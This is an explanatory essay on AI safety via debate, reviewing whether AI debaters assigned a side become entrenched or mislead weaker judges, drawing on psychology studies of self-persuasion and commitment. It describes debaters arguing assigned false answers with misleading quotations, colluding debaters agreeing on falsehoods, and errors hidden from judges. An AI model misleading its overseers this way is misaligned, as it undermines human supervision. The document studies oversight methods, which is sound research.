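# Does arguing for an assigned position entrench AI debaters and mislead judges?

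## How debate oversight works and where assigned positions could do harm

AI safety via debate is a proposed way to supervise AI systems that know more or reason better than their supervisors. Two AI debaters argue for different answers to a question, and a judge, either a person or a weaker AI model, reads the exchange and picks an answer. Irving, Christiano and Amodei introduced the idea in *AI safety via debate* (2018), and researchers have since tested many versions with human and machine debaters.

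In most of those trials, an experimenter assigns each debater an answer to defend, and one of the two answers is false. Psychologists have long studied people in that situation, and their work gives some grounds for worry. People who argue an assigned side may come to believe it and may grow more committed as the exchange goes on. A skilled advocate may also persuade an audience without having the better evidence. Whether any of this undermines an AI debate depends a good deal on the debate procedure.

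### Why the judge is weaker than the debaters

Developers shape chat models largely through human approval. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and developers train the first model to give answers that the second scores highly. This works as long as people can tell good answers from bad ones, but when they can't, it trains the model to sound truthful whether or not it is. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) designed the experiments in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* around this problem.

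*Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), gives the example of a model that writes code for people who cannot tell from reading it whether it will run. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues list five bottlenecks in human supervision, one of which is verification that requires more expertise than humans have. AI safety research is also affected. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) describes much of it as "fuzzy" work, where there are no clear criteria for success and human judgement of the results is systematically flawed.

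Researchers call the general problem scalable oversight. The judge has to be weaker than the debaters because the strongest system available is the one that needs checking. Human time is also expensive, so Irving and colleagues expected models trained to imitate human judges to decide most debates. Experiments often use weaker language models as judges for the same reason.

### One debate from question to reward

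In an invented example, a twenty-page story tells how Ilse, who owns a small fishing boat, sells it in the autumn after a bad storm. The debaters have the whole story, but the judge has never read it and won't be able to. The judge must decide whether Ilse sells the boat to pay her brother Jonas's debt or because she is afraid to go out again. The correct answer is the debt.

A coin toss now assigns the sides. Alice, one copy of a large language model (LLM), must defend the debt answer, and Bob, another copy, must defend the fear answer. Their instructions are nearly identical and contain the rules, the assigned answer and the transcript so far. If someone had asked Bob before the toss, Bob might well have chosen the debt answer too.

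Alice and Bob write their opening speeches at the same time, without seeing each other's. Alice quotes a line in which Ilse carries the money straight to Jonas's landlord. Bob quotes Ilse saying "I never want to see that hull again." Software checks each quotation against the story and marks the ones that match. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) instruct the judge to trust only the marked quotations. They also give each debater a scratchpad, hidden from the other players, for working out what to argue.

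In the rebuttals, Alice replies that Ilse says the line about the hull to a buyer who has just asked about her odd price, and that the price is exactly what Jonas owes. Bob answers that a frightened seller takes the first figure that comes to mind, and that where the money went afterwards does not show why she sold. Bob's quotation is genuine and his reply isn't stupid, but his choice of what to quote is misleading.

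Debate formats differ in the order of speaking. When debaters write at the same time, neither can answer the other's newest point until the next round. When they take turns, the second speaker gets one extra reply, which is the last word. Experimenters often fix the number of rounds at three and cap the length of each speech, so that a debater cannot win just by writing more.

At the end of the debate, the judge chooses an answer. Michael and colleagues, who worked mostly with human debaters, have the judge state a probability for each answer after every round and decide whether to continue. The judge's score is log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*, where *p* is the final probability on the correct answer and *t* is the number of times the judge asked for another round. Each debater scores log₂ of the final probability on their own answer. The best possible score is zero. If the judge continues twice and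 stops at 80 per cent for the debt, the judge scores about −0.42, Alice −0.32 and Bob −2.32. The debaters' scores don't depend on which answer is correct, so Bob gains as much by persuading the judge of a wrong answer as Alice does by persuading the judge of the right one.

Irving and colleagues intended the verdict as a training reward, so whatever wins debates would become more common in the model's behaviour. After training, the system can answer without a debate. Many experiments only collect verdicts and don't train any model.

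### The premise, and what it takes for granted

The scheme depends on one empirical claim, which Irving and colleagues state as "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." A false answer has to fit every relevant fact in the story, so the opponent needs to find only one fact that it does not fit. Bob can explain away the price of the boat, but his explanation is a new claim that Alice can also challenge.

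This is also why a debate can be short. In Irving and colleagues' example, someone asks where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Alice objects that the passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that the expedited service takes two weeks. If Alice has no further answer, Bali wins, even though the debaters haven't discussed other considerations, such as beaches. They have followed a single path through a large tree of possible arguments. Since each debater picks the strongest move available, the end of that path is evidence about the rest of the tree. Debaters can't change their proposals, so Alice would lose by switching from Alaska to Hawaii halfway through.

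The proposal has a counterpart in complexity theory, which sorts problems by the resources needed to solve them. In this version, the judge is a fast program *H* that checks statements about a question *q*. If one debater supplies a supporting statement *x*, the program can settle questions of the form "there is an *x* such that *H*(*q*, *x*) holds", which make up the class NP. If an opponent may then reply with any *y*, the program can settle questions of a more general form, "there is an *x* such that for every *y*, *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) holds". If the number of alternating moves can grow polynomially with the length of the question, perfect play settles every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Irving and colleagues offer this only as an analogy. The proof requires two perfect players and a judge that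 makes no mistakes on the final check.

For debate to work with real debaters, several conditions must hold. The two must be about equally strong, since a much stronger Alice could tell lies that Bob cannot refute. Using copies of one model mostly ensures this. They must also compete, because two debaters that cooperate could agree on a falsehood. Finally, the honest debater must be able to find the flaw in its opponent's argument. UK AISI lists as a known problem that an error can be hidden too well for the opponent to point it out.

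The judge must be able to follow the decisive step and be willing to act on it. On this point, Irving and colleagues worried about belief bias, which is rating an argument by whether one already accepts its conclusion. Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, describe debate as an amplifier. A biased judge who corrects the bias once someone points it out will reach better answers than they could alone. But if the judge enjoys having the bias confirmed, the debaters have a reason to confirm it. Irving and Askell suspect that debate makes matters worse when the judge's ability is below some threshold, though they say this is an intuition that could be wrong. People might also be above the threshold on some questions and below it on others.

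### Why experimenters assign the sides

The 2018 proposal does not require assigned positions. Irving and colleagues let both players choose what to argue, including the same answer. They saw this as a safety advantage over a courtroom, because no one is rewarded for defending something chosen to be false.

Their experimental designs deliberately depart from this by assigning one player to be honest and the other to lie, because the test requires a liar. Two human debaters who could choose might both tell the truth out of habit, leaving the judge with nothing to decide. If the honest player beats every possible liar, honesty is the winning strategy, and training that finds the winning strategy should produce an honest system.

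Language models bring a similar difficulty, since developers have trained them to be truthful. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, were concerned that two such debaters would drift into the same position and just word it differently, so they require each one to keep to a single coherent line. Khan and colleagues had to deal with debaters that conceded outright when they could not build a case for a wrong answer. A concession tells the judge which answer is right, so a study with many of them will make debate look better than it is. Khan and colleagues recommend long stories as material partly because a story of several thousand words usually contains a line that seems to support the wrong answer.

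Assigning positions also lets experimenters distinguish a debater's skill from the ease of its case. They can have Alice and Bob swap answers, run the debate again and average the two outcomes. But the setup is somewhat artificial because one debater is told to argue for a wrong answer. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) therefore also examines debates in which one side defends the answer it would have given anyway.

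Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which a single AI, the consultant, argues for one answer and takes questions from the judge, with no opponent. In the invented case, Bob would be alone with the judge, and the price of the boat might never come up. Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy as a worst-case version of RLHF, in which a person rates an expert that may be misleading them. They assign the consultant the wrong answer exactly half the time and double its length limit so that the judge reads about as much per round as in a debate. Kenton and colleagues caution that assigning the wrong answer this often makes consultancy rather easy to beat, since an ordinary model trained with RLHF would presumably be right more than half the time.

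Hiding the story from the judge creates an information asymmetry, which stands in for a difference in ability. Supervision of superhuman systems is hard to study directly because such systems do not exist yet and because nobody can check the outcome on some tasks. Irving and colleagues therefore proposed using debaters who know more than the judge in place of debaters who think better. The experimenter knows the right answer, and the judge cannot work it out alone. The substitution is imperfect because a judge who lacks only the text can grasp the point about the price as soon as Alice quotes it, whereas a judge who cannot follow an argument gains little from seeing more of it. Some studies therefore give everyone the same information and pair strong debaters with a less capable judge.

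### Entrenchment, escalation and persuasion bias

Three things could go wrong once Bob is assigned a side. The first is entrenchment, in which Bob becomes lastingly less willing to give up the fear answer after defending it. This may come from self-persuasion, a shift in his own belief toward the assigned side. The second is escalation, in which confidence or commitment grows from round to round in a way the evidence does not justify. The third is persuasion bias, in which the judge favours a side for reasons unrelated to whether it is correct.

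Suppose Bob becomes entirely convinced that Ilse sold the boat out of fear. If Alice quotes the price and the judge sees its significance, the verdict is still right despite Bob's conviction. Now suppose Bob writes in his private scratchpad that the debt explains the sale. He can still pick the most moving lines about the storm, and a judge who finds fear the more natural motive may choose the wrong answer, misled by a debater who is not entrenched. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) observe in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* that exposing a flaw helps only if the judge recognises it as one. They single out length, professional-sounding jargon and whichever framing comes first as features that might sway a judge regardless of the facts.

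Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, think sincere error is a more serious problem. They define a lie as a claim the speaker believes is false, while most experiments count any defence of a wrong answer as a lie. A debater that sincerely believes a wrong answer might argue as well as its opponent, which would undermine the premise. This objection seems right about part of the premise. If lying is hard because a truthful model argues weakly for claims it believes are false, a model that believes its wrong answer doesn't have that weakness. But lying is also hard because the facts contradict the claim, and Bob's beliefs don't change the fact that the price of the boat equals the debt.

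Escalation can also occur without entrenchment. Bob's confidence might rise over three rounds and then be lost, because the next debate starts from a fresh copy of the model with no memory of this one. Entrenchment lasts in a language model only if the earlier conversation carries over or training changes the model itself. A refusal to concede also reveals little when the rules make a debater lose for changing its answer. Irving and colleagues considered a variant in which a separate agent makes each statement, so that the seventh speaker has no motive to defend the second speaker's mistake. The judge would then have to score every statement, which may be much harder than scoring a whole debate.

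Escalation can also do harm indirectly. In the 2018 game, a debater resigns when it no longer expects to change the judge's mind, and its resignation settles the debate. An overconfident debater keeps arguing, which leaves the judge with more bad arguments to sort through. Low confidence is also a risk, because a debater that expects to lose has reason to try something misleading if only winning counts. Irving and colleagues compare a losing debater to a Go player who is behind and starts a large fight, which worsens the expected score but improves the odds of winning.

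### What studies measure in a debater

Because these effects differ, what an experimenter records matters. The assignment determines which side a debater defends, so recording that side gives no information about what the model would otherwise answer.

Win confidence is a debater's estimate of its chance of winning. Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, ask each model for a private bet between 0 and 100 after every speech and tell it to think of the number as dollars. Only one side can win, so if both debaters bet 75, at least one has overestimated its chances. The debate topics are policy motions with no agreed right answer, which suits a study of win confidence but leaves no way to check whether a debater has moved toward or away from the truth.

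A model's stated belief is the answer it gives when asked directly, outside its role as debater. Carro and colleagues (2025) ask a model each question five times before any debate and take the most common answer. They then reword the question and discard it if any model's answer changes. This filters out answers that depend on phrasing, but it still records only what the model says.

Bob could defend the fear answer, bet 70 on winning and still say, when asked directly, that Ilse sold the boat to pay the debt. These are consistent, just as a barrister can expect to win a weak case. So a bet that rises from 60 to 80 over three rounds may show escalation, but it is not evidence of self-persuasion. To detect self-persuasion, an experimenter has to ask Bob, both before assigning him a side and after the debate, why Ilse sold the boat.

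## What arguing an assigned side does to people

In 1954, the psychologists Irving Janis and Bert King reported that when people improvised a speech for a view they disagreed with, their private opinions shifted toward the view they had argued for. Their opinions shifted more than those of people who only listened, or who read out a prepared text and concentrated on their delivery. Janis and King thought that improvising led the speakers to come up with new arguments, which they then found convincing.

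Festinger and Carlsmith proposed a different explanation in *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance* (1959). People feel an uncomfortable tension, which Festinger called cognitive dissonance, when they hold two conflicting thoughts, such as "that was dull" and "I just told someone it was fun". Deciding that it wasn't so dull removes the tension. Having a good excuse for the statement also reduces the tension, because dissonance depends on *D*/(*D* + *C*), where *D* is everything that conflicts with the statement and *C* is everything that justifies making it. A large payment adds to *C*, so people who are paid more to say something should end up believing it less.

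To test this, they had 71 Stanford students spend an hour on dull tasks, first filling and emptying a tray of spools with one hand, then repeatedly giving 48 pegs a quarter turn. The experimenter offered some of them $1 or $20 to tell the next participant, in fact a hired student, that the tasks were enjoyable. Later the students rated how enjoyable the tasks were from −5 to +5. The average was −0.45 for students who had not told anyone the tasks were enjoyable, −0.05 for the $20 group and +1.35 for the $1 group. Two raters also scored recordings of the conversations to check whether the $1 group had put more effort into improvising. The $20 group scored slightly higher, so extra effort could not explain the result.

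But each group had only 20 people, and Festinger and Carlsmith had dropped 11 others, seven of them from the $1 group. Some of the 11 had refused the money or told the hired student the truth. Their opinions were probably the hardest to change, so leaving them out can make the effect look larger than it is.

### When the arguer has no choice of side

The two explanations predict different effects on a debater whose side is chosen by coin toss. Later dissonance researchers used how free people felt to refuse, rather than how much they were paid, as the central test. The coin toss gives the debater a complete excuse for arguing the side, so on this version of the theory the debater's views should change very little. If biased search for arguments is the cause, the excuse makes no difference. Someone preparing one side looks for reasons to support it, finds some, and later judges the question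 by the reasons that come to mind, without allowing for the one-sided search.

Biased search also implies that it matters when people learn their side. Babcock and colleagues tested this in 1995 with a mock trial in which pairs of participants bargained over a settlement. Some learned whom they represented before reading the case materials, and others learned afterwards. *Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2021) reports the results in a survey of laboratory work. The two members of a pair ended up about one standard deviation further apart when they knew their side before reading, both on what settlement was fair and on what the judge would award. An exact replication in 2019 found effects about half as large, 0.65 and 0.39 standard deviations. An AI debater that receives its assigned answer and the story in the same prompt resembles the bargainers who knew their side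 before reading.

Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of choice itself in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, recruiting 4,898 students through 39 laboratories in 19 countries. At nearly every site, the topic was a substantial rise in the university's own tuition fees. Experimenters simply told one group to write arguments for the rise. They gave a second group the same task, but reminded them that it was voluntary and asked whether they were willing. A third group, who also had a choice, wrote about other policies for a committee to look into. Everyone had up to five minutes to write, then rated the fee rise from 1 to 9.

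Having a choice made no measurable difference to the students' opinions. Those with a choice averaged 2.60 out of 9 and those under instruction 2.66, a gap of −0.03 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval −0.10 to 0.04). The 1983 experiment that Vaidis and colleagues took as their model found an effect of choice of 2.4 standard deviations, with ten people in each group. Students who wrote about something else averaged 2.14, so arguing for the fee rise made opinions of it more favourable by about a quarter of a standard deviation, with or without a choice. On average, the students who argued for the rise still firmly opposed it.

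Students who argued for the rise reported more discomfort and inner conflict while writing, as dissonance theory predicts. But among those with a choice, the ones who felt most conflicted were the least favourable to the rise afterwards. This does not fit well with the idea that people change their minds to relieve the conflict, although strong opponents of higher fees would presumably feel more conflict and also change their views less. The students may have persuaded themselves with their own arguments, or writing against their own views may have bothered them whether or not they had a choice. Vaidis and colleagues could not rule out either explanation of the shift.

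Some critics replied that the instructed students had never felt unfree. These students rated their freedom to decline at 4.4 out of 9 on average, against 6.5 for the students who got the reminder. Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024), in *When Replication Fails*, answered that nine earlier studies had even higher ratings in their supposedly unfree groups, and that researchers had still read those studies as support for dissonance theory. They also accept that failing to replicate one procedure does not refute the theory. The criticism seems partly fair, because a person who really has no say might behave differently from a student who suspects that refusing was an option.

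### The debating competitions

Competitive debaters come closer to having no say in which side they argue. Schwardmann and colleagues ran their own experiment, published in the *American Economic Review* in 2022, at four international competitions. Two took place in Munich and Rotterdam in 2019, and two were online events hosted from Amsterdam and London in 2020 and 2021. The 473 debaters came from 58 countries and argued 19 motions, such as "This house regrets the EU's introduction of the freedom of movement". In each round, a random draw decides which teams propose the motion and which oppose it. Debaters then have 15 minutes to prepare, without doing any research, and the debate lasts about an hour. Everyone knows the draw is random, so nobody can take the assignment as a hint about which side is right.

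The debaters filled in a survey just before the first speech and another after the last one, before they heard the results. Each survey measured three things:

- *Factual beliefs.* Debaters gave the probability that a statement was true, where the truth would suit one side. For the EU motion, one statement was that more than 35 per cent of UK respondents to a 2018 survey saw more disadvantages than advantages in the Schengen area.
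- *Confidence in the case.* Debaters gave the probability that a proposing team would come first in at least half of the other rooms debating the same motion. Leaving out their own room separates this from the win confidence that Prasad and Nguyen recorded in language models.
- *Attitudes.* Debaters divided money between a neutral charity and one connected with the motion.

They had a financial reason to be honest about the first two. A report of *r* per cent won a cash prize with probability 1 − (*R* − *r*/100)², where *R* is 1 if the statement turns out true and 0 if false. Someone who thinks a statement 70 per cent likely does best by reporting 70, which gives a 79 per cent chance of the prize. Reporting 90 would cut that to 75 per cent.

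At the start of the tournament, before anyone knew the motions, the future proposers and opponents had the same factual beliefs on average. The table shows the later gap between the two groups' beliefs.

| Measure | Gap after 15 minutes' preparation | Gap after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Factual beliefs (0 to 100) | 7.2 | 5.1 |
| Confidence in the case (0 to 100) | 5.9 (online events: 6.9) | 7.9 (online events only) |
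| Charity choice (nine steps) | 0.10, not significant | 0.20 |

The gaps in factual beliefs and confidence before the debate are each about a quarter of a standard deviation. Averaged over all three measures, the effect is about 21 per cent of the average in the earlier laboratory studies, but that includes the charity choice, which hardly changed before the debate. The other two measures alone are between a quarter and a third of the laboratory figure. Schwardmann and colleagues suspect that the laboratory effects are larger because journals were more willing to publish large effects and because researchers picked topics that left people plenty of room to persuade themselves. The topic did matter at the competitions. The gap in factual beliefs was more than three times the average on a motion about hiring private military companies to fight terrorism, and it was slightly reversed on a few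 other motions.

Hearing the other side for an hour did not reliably narrow any of the gaps. The experiment had about a 79 per cent chance of detecting a halving of the gap in factual beliefs, so it could easily have missed a smaller reduction. It also offers little evidence that the gaps widened, since the one-point rise in the confidence gap at the online events is well within the noise.

The debaters had listened to their opponents. At the online events, the number of arguments they could list for the other side rose from 2.8 to 3.5 over the debate. The gap in factual beliefs between debaters whose own politics fitted the motion and those whose politics did not also shrank, from 4.6 points to 1.4. Many of them had just spent an hour arguing against their own politics. Schwardmann and colleagues take this to mean that disagreement survives a debate when the debate itself keeps giving people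 a reason to defend their side. At the end of the qualifying rounds, on the second day, the gap in factual beliefs between the two assigned sides was still 80 per cent of its size right after the debates, even though the debaters had argued other motions in between. The tournaments ran for only two days, so nobody knows how long this gap lasted.

More experienced debaters showed a smaller gap in factual beliefs, about 4 points compared with about 10 for less experienced debaters, but both groups showed a gap of around 6 points in confidence. This is a correlation, and people who are less prone to the bias may stay in debating longer.

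At the online events, Schwardmann and colleagues also varied the prize for accuracy at random between €5 and €50. The gap in factual beliefs stayed at about 8 points with the larger prize. The confidence gap fell from 9 points to 5, but the estimate is too imprecise to tell this from chance. When the prize was €50, the bias cost debaters about €2 in expected winnings compared with the competitions' adjudicators, who answered the same questions with no side to defend. Debaters show the bias even though experienced members of the debating community know about it. When the adjudicators had to predict the debaters' answers, they expected a gap in factual beliefs of 10 points, and the actual gap was 8.

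The main result has held up on re-analysis. In *Replicating Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (AER 2022)*, Brunetti, Cameron and colleagues (2024) applied different statistical models to the same data. The gap in factual beliefs fell only to 6.2 points when they controlled for beliefs at the start of the tournament, and the other checks changed little. This tests the calculations, but nobody has yet repeated the experiment with new debaters.

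Brunetti and colleagues found that, compared with the baseline survey, debaters who argued for a motion moved 9.3 points toward it, while those who argued against it showed no reliable movement. Schwardmann and colleagues had used the adjudicators' answers as the neutral point and concluded that both sides shifted equally. Random assignment can't show which result is right, because it guarantees only that the difference between the sides is real. How much each side moved depends on the choice of neutral point.

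### Where the shift comes from

Biased search seems to explain only part of the shift. After preparing, debaters in the competitions had on average almost one more argument for their own side than for the other. Schwardmann and colleagues estimate that this imbalance accounts for 44 per cent of the effect on confidence but only 14 per cent of the effect on factual beliefs. These figures are rough because they rely on debaters' own counts of their arguments, but most of the shift in factual beliefs still seems to have some other cause.

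One possible explanation is simply that people want their side to win. *The automatic influence of advocacy on lawyers and novices* (Melnikoff and Strohminger, 2020) reports ten experiments, the first of which involved hardly any arguing. Participants read about Harrison, an executive on trial for embezzlement. The story told them whether he had done it, so they had no doubt about the verdict. They then drew the role of prosecutor or defence attorney in a computer game. Defence attorneys only had to hit the space bar whenever the word "GUILTY" appeared under Harrison's photograph, and prosecutors did the same for "INNOCENT". The five best players in each role would get $10.

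Participants also read about other things Harrison had done, such as carrying an old woman's groceries upstairs or stealing an unlocked bicycle, and said whether each act reflected his true self. Defence attorneys said it did for 77 per cent of the good deeds and 33 per cent of the bad ones. Prosecutors said it did for just under half of the good deeds and 69 per cent of the bad ones.

In some of the later experiments, Melnikoff and Strohminger measured beliefs before participants had done any advocating, and the bias was already there. Professional lawyers showed it, as did people who could win money for a correct belief. The first result was probably large partly because of the question asked, since there are no facts about a stranger's true self to constrain people's opinions. But it is hard to see how pressing a space bar could have given anyone arguments.

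Studies of legal training are consistent with this. Spamann (2020), in *Extension*, randomly assigned law students a side in a classroom argument and found that within 40 minutes their predictions of the outcome favoured that side. Reminding them that prediction calls for a more neutral view than advocacy did not help. Engel and Glöckner (2013), in *Role-Induced Bias in Court*, had people act as prosecutor or defence counsel, then predict the court's ruling once the role was over. Their predictions were still biased towards the side they had represented, despite a substantial reward for accuracy. Engel and Glöckner attribute this to coherence effects, in which people reinterpret the evidence until it fits together as one story. This would explain why the bias outlasts the role, since people would still be judging the evidence as they had reinterpreted it.

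### Whether conviction wins debates, and how long it lasts

Some theorists think the purpose of self-persuasion is to persuade others. A speaker who believes the case has no nervous signs to hide, so people might deceive themselves to be more convincing. If this is right, it bears on Carro and colleagues' worry that a sincerely mistaken AI debater may argue as well as an honest one.

In the competitions, debaters whose beliefs matched their assigned side got slightly higher scores from the adjudicators. This was also true in the cleanest comparison, which uses beliefs from the start of the tournament, when only chance determined whether debaters' later sides would match their beliefs. But none of the three estimates that Schwardmann and colleagues report is significant at the usual 5 per cent level, and they call the evidence only indicative. Brunetti and colleagues could not reproduce this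 part of the analysis, because releasing individual scores would have identified the debaters.

The results were different in moot courts, which are mock appeals for law students. *Do Lawyers Really Believe Their Own Hype and Should They?* covers competitions at three US law schools, where students also argue a randomly assigned side. Afterwards, most students thought the law favoured their assigned side. However, their legal writing instructors judged the more overconfident students to be worse advocates. Perhaps students who can't see the weak points in a case don't prepare for them, though weaker students may also just be worse at judging cases. Together, the two studies give no firm reason to think that conviction makes an advocate more effective.

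Both settings leave out people who care strongly about the question beforehand. In *The Ideological Turing Test for Moderation of Outgroup Affective Animosity*, Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2025) randomly assigned 203 participants to argue either their own view or the opposite one on contested policy issues such as abortion regulation. To win, a participant had to make the better argument and also pass as a sincere believer. People who argued the opposite view moved toward it, by 0.91 standard deviations when they wrote alone and 0.51 when they debated someone in a text chat. A smaller change remained two to six weeks later. How far participants moved was unrelated to how well judges thought they performed. The difference between writing and debating may mean little, because the researchers ran the writing sessions after the debates, with different people, and the writing group had only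 52 participants.

Here, arguing an assigned side made people less committed to what they already thought. Self-persuasion moves people toward whichever answer they are assigned, so it harms those who were right and must defend the wrong answer, and helps those who were wrong and must defend the right one. Two copies of the same model start a debate with the same view, and one of them is always assigned the wrong answer. If both shifted as people do, their beliefs would diverge, but the average of those beliefs would not necessarily get worse.

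These experiments show that people's opinions are still shifted a day or some weeks after they argue a side, but none directly measures entrenchment, meaning whether they also become less willing to change their minds. To measure that, an experimenter would have to give people strong new evidence against the side they had argued and compare them with people who had never argued it. The hour of opposing speeches at the competitions comes closest to this test, but the debaters were still defending their side while they listened.

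### A debater with no reputation to protect

In people, at least, concern for reputation can't be the whole cause of the shift. The debaters at the competitions gave their shifted answers on a survey form before they spoke in the debate, and everyone in the room knew that sides had been assigned at random. Public commitment may well add to the effect later, but the effect starts without it. So it might not disappear in a language model just because the model has no reputation to protect.

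What carries over to a model depends on which explanation is right. The usual account of dissonance requires a feeling of discomfort, and we need not assume that Bob, the debater from the invented case who must argue that Ilse sold her boat out of fear, feels any. Biased search can happen without any such feeling. By the end of his preparation, Bob's scratchpad may hold six points for fear and one for the debt. If the experimenter then asks him in the same conversation why Ilse sold the boat, his answer depends on a text that is mostly about fear.

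This gives three testable predictions. Bob's stated belief should shift after he prepares and before his opponent, Alice, says anything. It should shift less if he also has to write out the best case for the debt. A fresh copy of the model that has never seen the scratchpad should show no shift. The space-bar experiment is harder to apply to models, because an instruction to win might affect a model the way wanting to win affects a person, or it might affect only what the model writes as a debater.

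The human figures are a poor guide to how large any such shift would be. Competitive debaters were guessing at obscure statistics they couldn't look up, whereas Bob can reread the line about the price of the boat as often as he likes. They also remembered earlier debates, and over the years some of them apparently learned to keep their factual beliefs steadier. Bob carries nothing over from one debate to the next unless his developers train him on the results. No study has followed a person through many thousands of assigned debates with a reward for every win, so the human evidence doesn't show what that kind of training would do.

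## How earlier statements bind people and models

By the second round of a debate, each debater has earlier statements to defend. In the invented case, Bob has told the judge that a frightened seller takes the first figure that comes to mind. When Alice attacks this claim, he can drop it or spend his next speech defending it. Psychologists have studied two pressures to defend it, neither of which requires self-persuasion. Public commitment is the pressure to stand by a statement that other people know about. Escalation of commitment is the tendency to put more into a course of action that is going badly because of what one has already put in.

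### Written answers and group pressure

In the early 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch showed people a line and asked which of three other lines had the same length. Hired participants answered first, and on most trials they all gave the same wrong answer. People who did the task alone rarely made a mistake, but those in a group sometimes gave the same wrong answer as the others. *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (Deutsch and Gerard, 1955) describes a repeat of the experiment with 101 students at New York University, some of whom wrote down an answer before learning what the others had chosen.

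In one version, each student sat with three hired participants who answered aloud. In another, students sat behind partitions and pressed buttons, while lamps controlled by an accomplice seemed to show the choices of three other people. Each student made 36 judgements, and on 24 of them the others agreed on a wrong answer. The table shows how often, on average, students made errors in the same direction as the others.

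| What the student wrote first | Errors behind partitions | Errors face to face |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.92 | 7.08 |
| Answer on an erasable pad, wiped after each trial | 3.90 | not tested |
| Answer on an unsigned sheet, thrown away later | 1.37 | 1.67 |
| Answer on a signed sheet, handed to the experimenter | 1.38 | 2.52 |

Deutsch and Gerard distinguished two reasons for going along with a group. Informational influence means taking other people's answers as evidence about the correct answer. Normative influence means wanting to meet an expectation, either someone else's or one's own. They concluded that writing an answer down creates an expectation that one will stand by it, and that this expectation is stronger when other people share it.

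The unsigned sheet doesn't fit the second half of that conclusion well, because it reduced errors as much as the signed one even though nobody was going to collect it. Deutsch and Gerard suspected that students felt others could see answers they had written down and couldn't erase. With the pad, the experimenters had made it very clear that nobody else would ever know what the students had written. Another possible explanation is that a sheet keeps a whole series of earlier answers in view, while a pad holds only one.

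The students with pads could still see their own answers when they responded, because they wiped the pads only after pressing the button. Seeing their own answers can therefore explain the drop from 5.92 errors to 3.90, but the further drop to about 1.4 must come from the record being lasting or public. Each group had only 11 to 13 students, so these drops are rough estimates.

Commitment made these students more accurate because the task was easy and their first answer was nearly always right. Deutsch and Gerard concluded that groups could use commitment to support independent judgement. But commitment also makes a wrong first answer harder to give up, and when sides are assigned, one debater always starts with a wrong answer.

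### Putting more money into a failing investment

In *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, Staw (1976) asked people to imagine they were a company's financial executive. They chose which of two divisions would get $10 million for research and development, learned how both divisions had done over the next five years, and then divided another $20 million between them. Other participants started at the second decision and learned that someone else had made the first. People gave a failing division much more of the new money if they had chosen it themselves. A rational investor would ignore who made the first choice, because it doesn't affect what the next dollar will earn.

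Later attempts to repeat this have had mixed results. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021), in *Economics and Business Review*, gave the task to 365 Polish speakers, about half as many again as Staw had tested. Participants put more money into whichever division was doing better, regardless of who had made the first choice. Singer and Singer (1986), in *Individual Differences and the Escalation of Commitment Paradigm*, used only the condition in which people had made the first choice and it had gone badly, and they also observed no escalation. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) followed a plan registered in advance and found partial support for Staw's result.

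In the original study, Staw's participants had to justify their first choice briefly in writing and put their names on every page of the case materials. Białek and colleagues left the justification out of the Polish version because explaining a choice also makes people remember the material better. That is a reasonable way to test responsibility alone, but the written justification may have produced part of Staw's effect, since Deutsch and Gerard's students became much harder to sway after writing down a single letter. This possibility matters for debate because debaters do little except justify their side in writing.

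Staw's participants also chose their division, whereas debaters are assigned a side by coin toss. The simplest reading of his result suggests that debaters should escalate less, like executives who inherit someone else's decision. But *Psychological antecedents of escalation behavior* (1996) found that, in a sample of 257 undergraduates, being responsible for the outcome and getting bad results both contributed to escalation. Neither was necessary for it, so people can apparently escalate on a decision they didn't make.

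Schultze and colleagues (2012) found that people who were responsible for the first decision judged the information they already had as more favourable to reinvesting, which explained part of the effect of responsibility on escalation. They did not go looking for information that supported their decision. A debater is in a similar position during the rebuttals, when Bob has to judge how much damage is done by quotes that Alice chose.

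### Showing a model its own first answer

When a person repeats an answer, it is hard to tell whether they are committed to it or still find the evidence convincing, because experimenters can't make them forget what they said. With a language model, experimenters can delete the earlier answer from the prompt. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) based an experiment on this in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*.

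Kumaran and colleagues mainly tested Gemma 3 12B, a fairly small open model from Google. They asked it for the latitude of a city and gave it two options, a and b. In a second prompt, they repeated the question and offered advice from a fictional language model. They told Gemma how often this adviser was right, from 50 to 100 per cent of the time. The adviser's answer agreed with Gemma's first answer, disagreed with it, or was blanked out. The second prompt showed Gemma's first answer in half of the conditions and "xx" in its place in the other half. Gemma then gave a final answer. The researchers put 2,000 questions through every combination.

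The visible answer gives Gemma no new information about the city, because Gemma produced it from the same stored knowledge it can use the second time. The question and the advice are also the same in both conditions. So if Gemma keeps its answer more often when that answer is visible, the answer's visibility must be the cause.

Kumaran and colleagues also needed to measure Gemma's confidence without asking for it, since a stated confidence would have been one more statement for the model to stay consistent with. They used the probabilities that the model assigned to "a" and "b" as its next word. The raw probabilities were too extreme, so they rescaled them to match how often the model was right.

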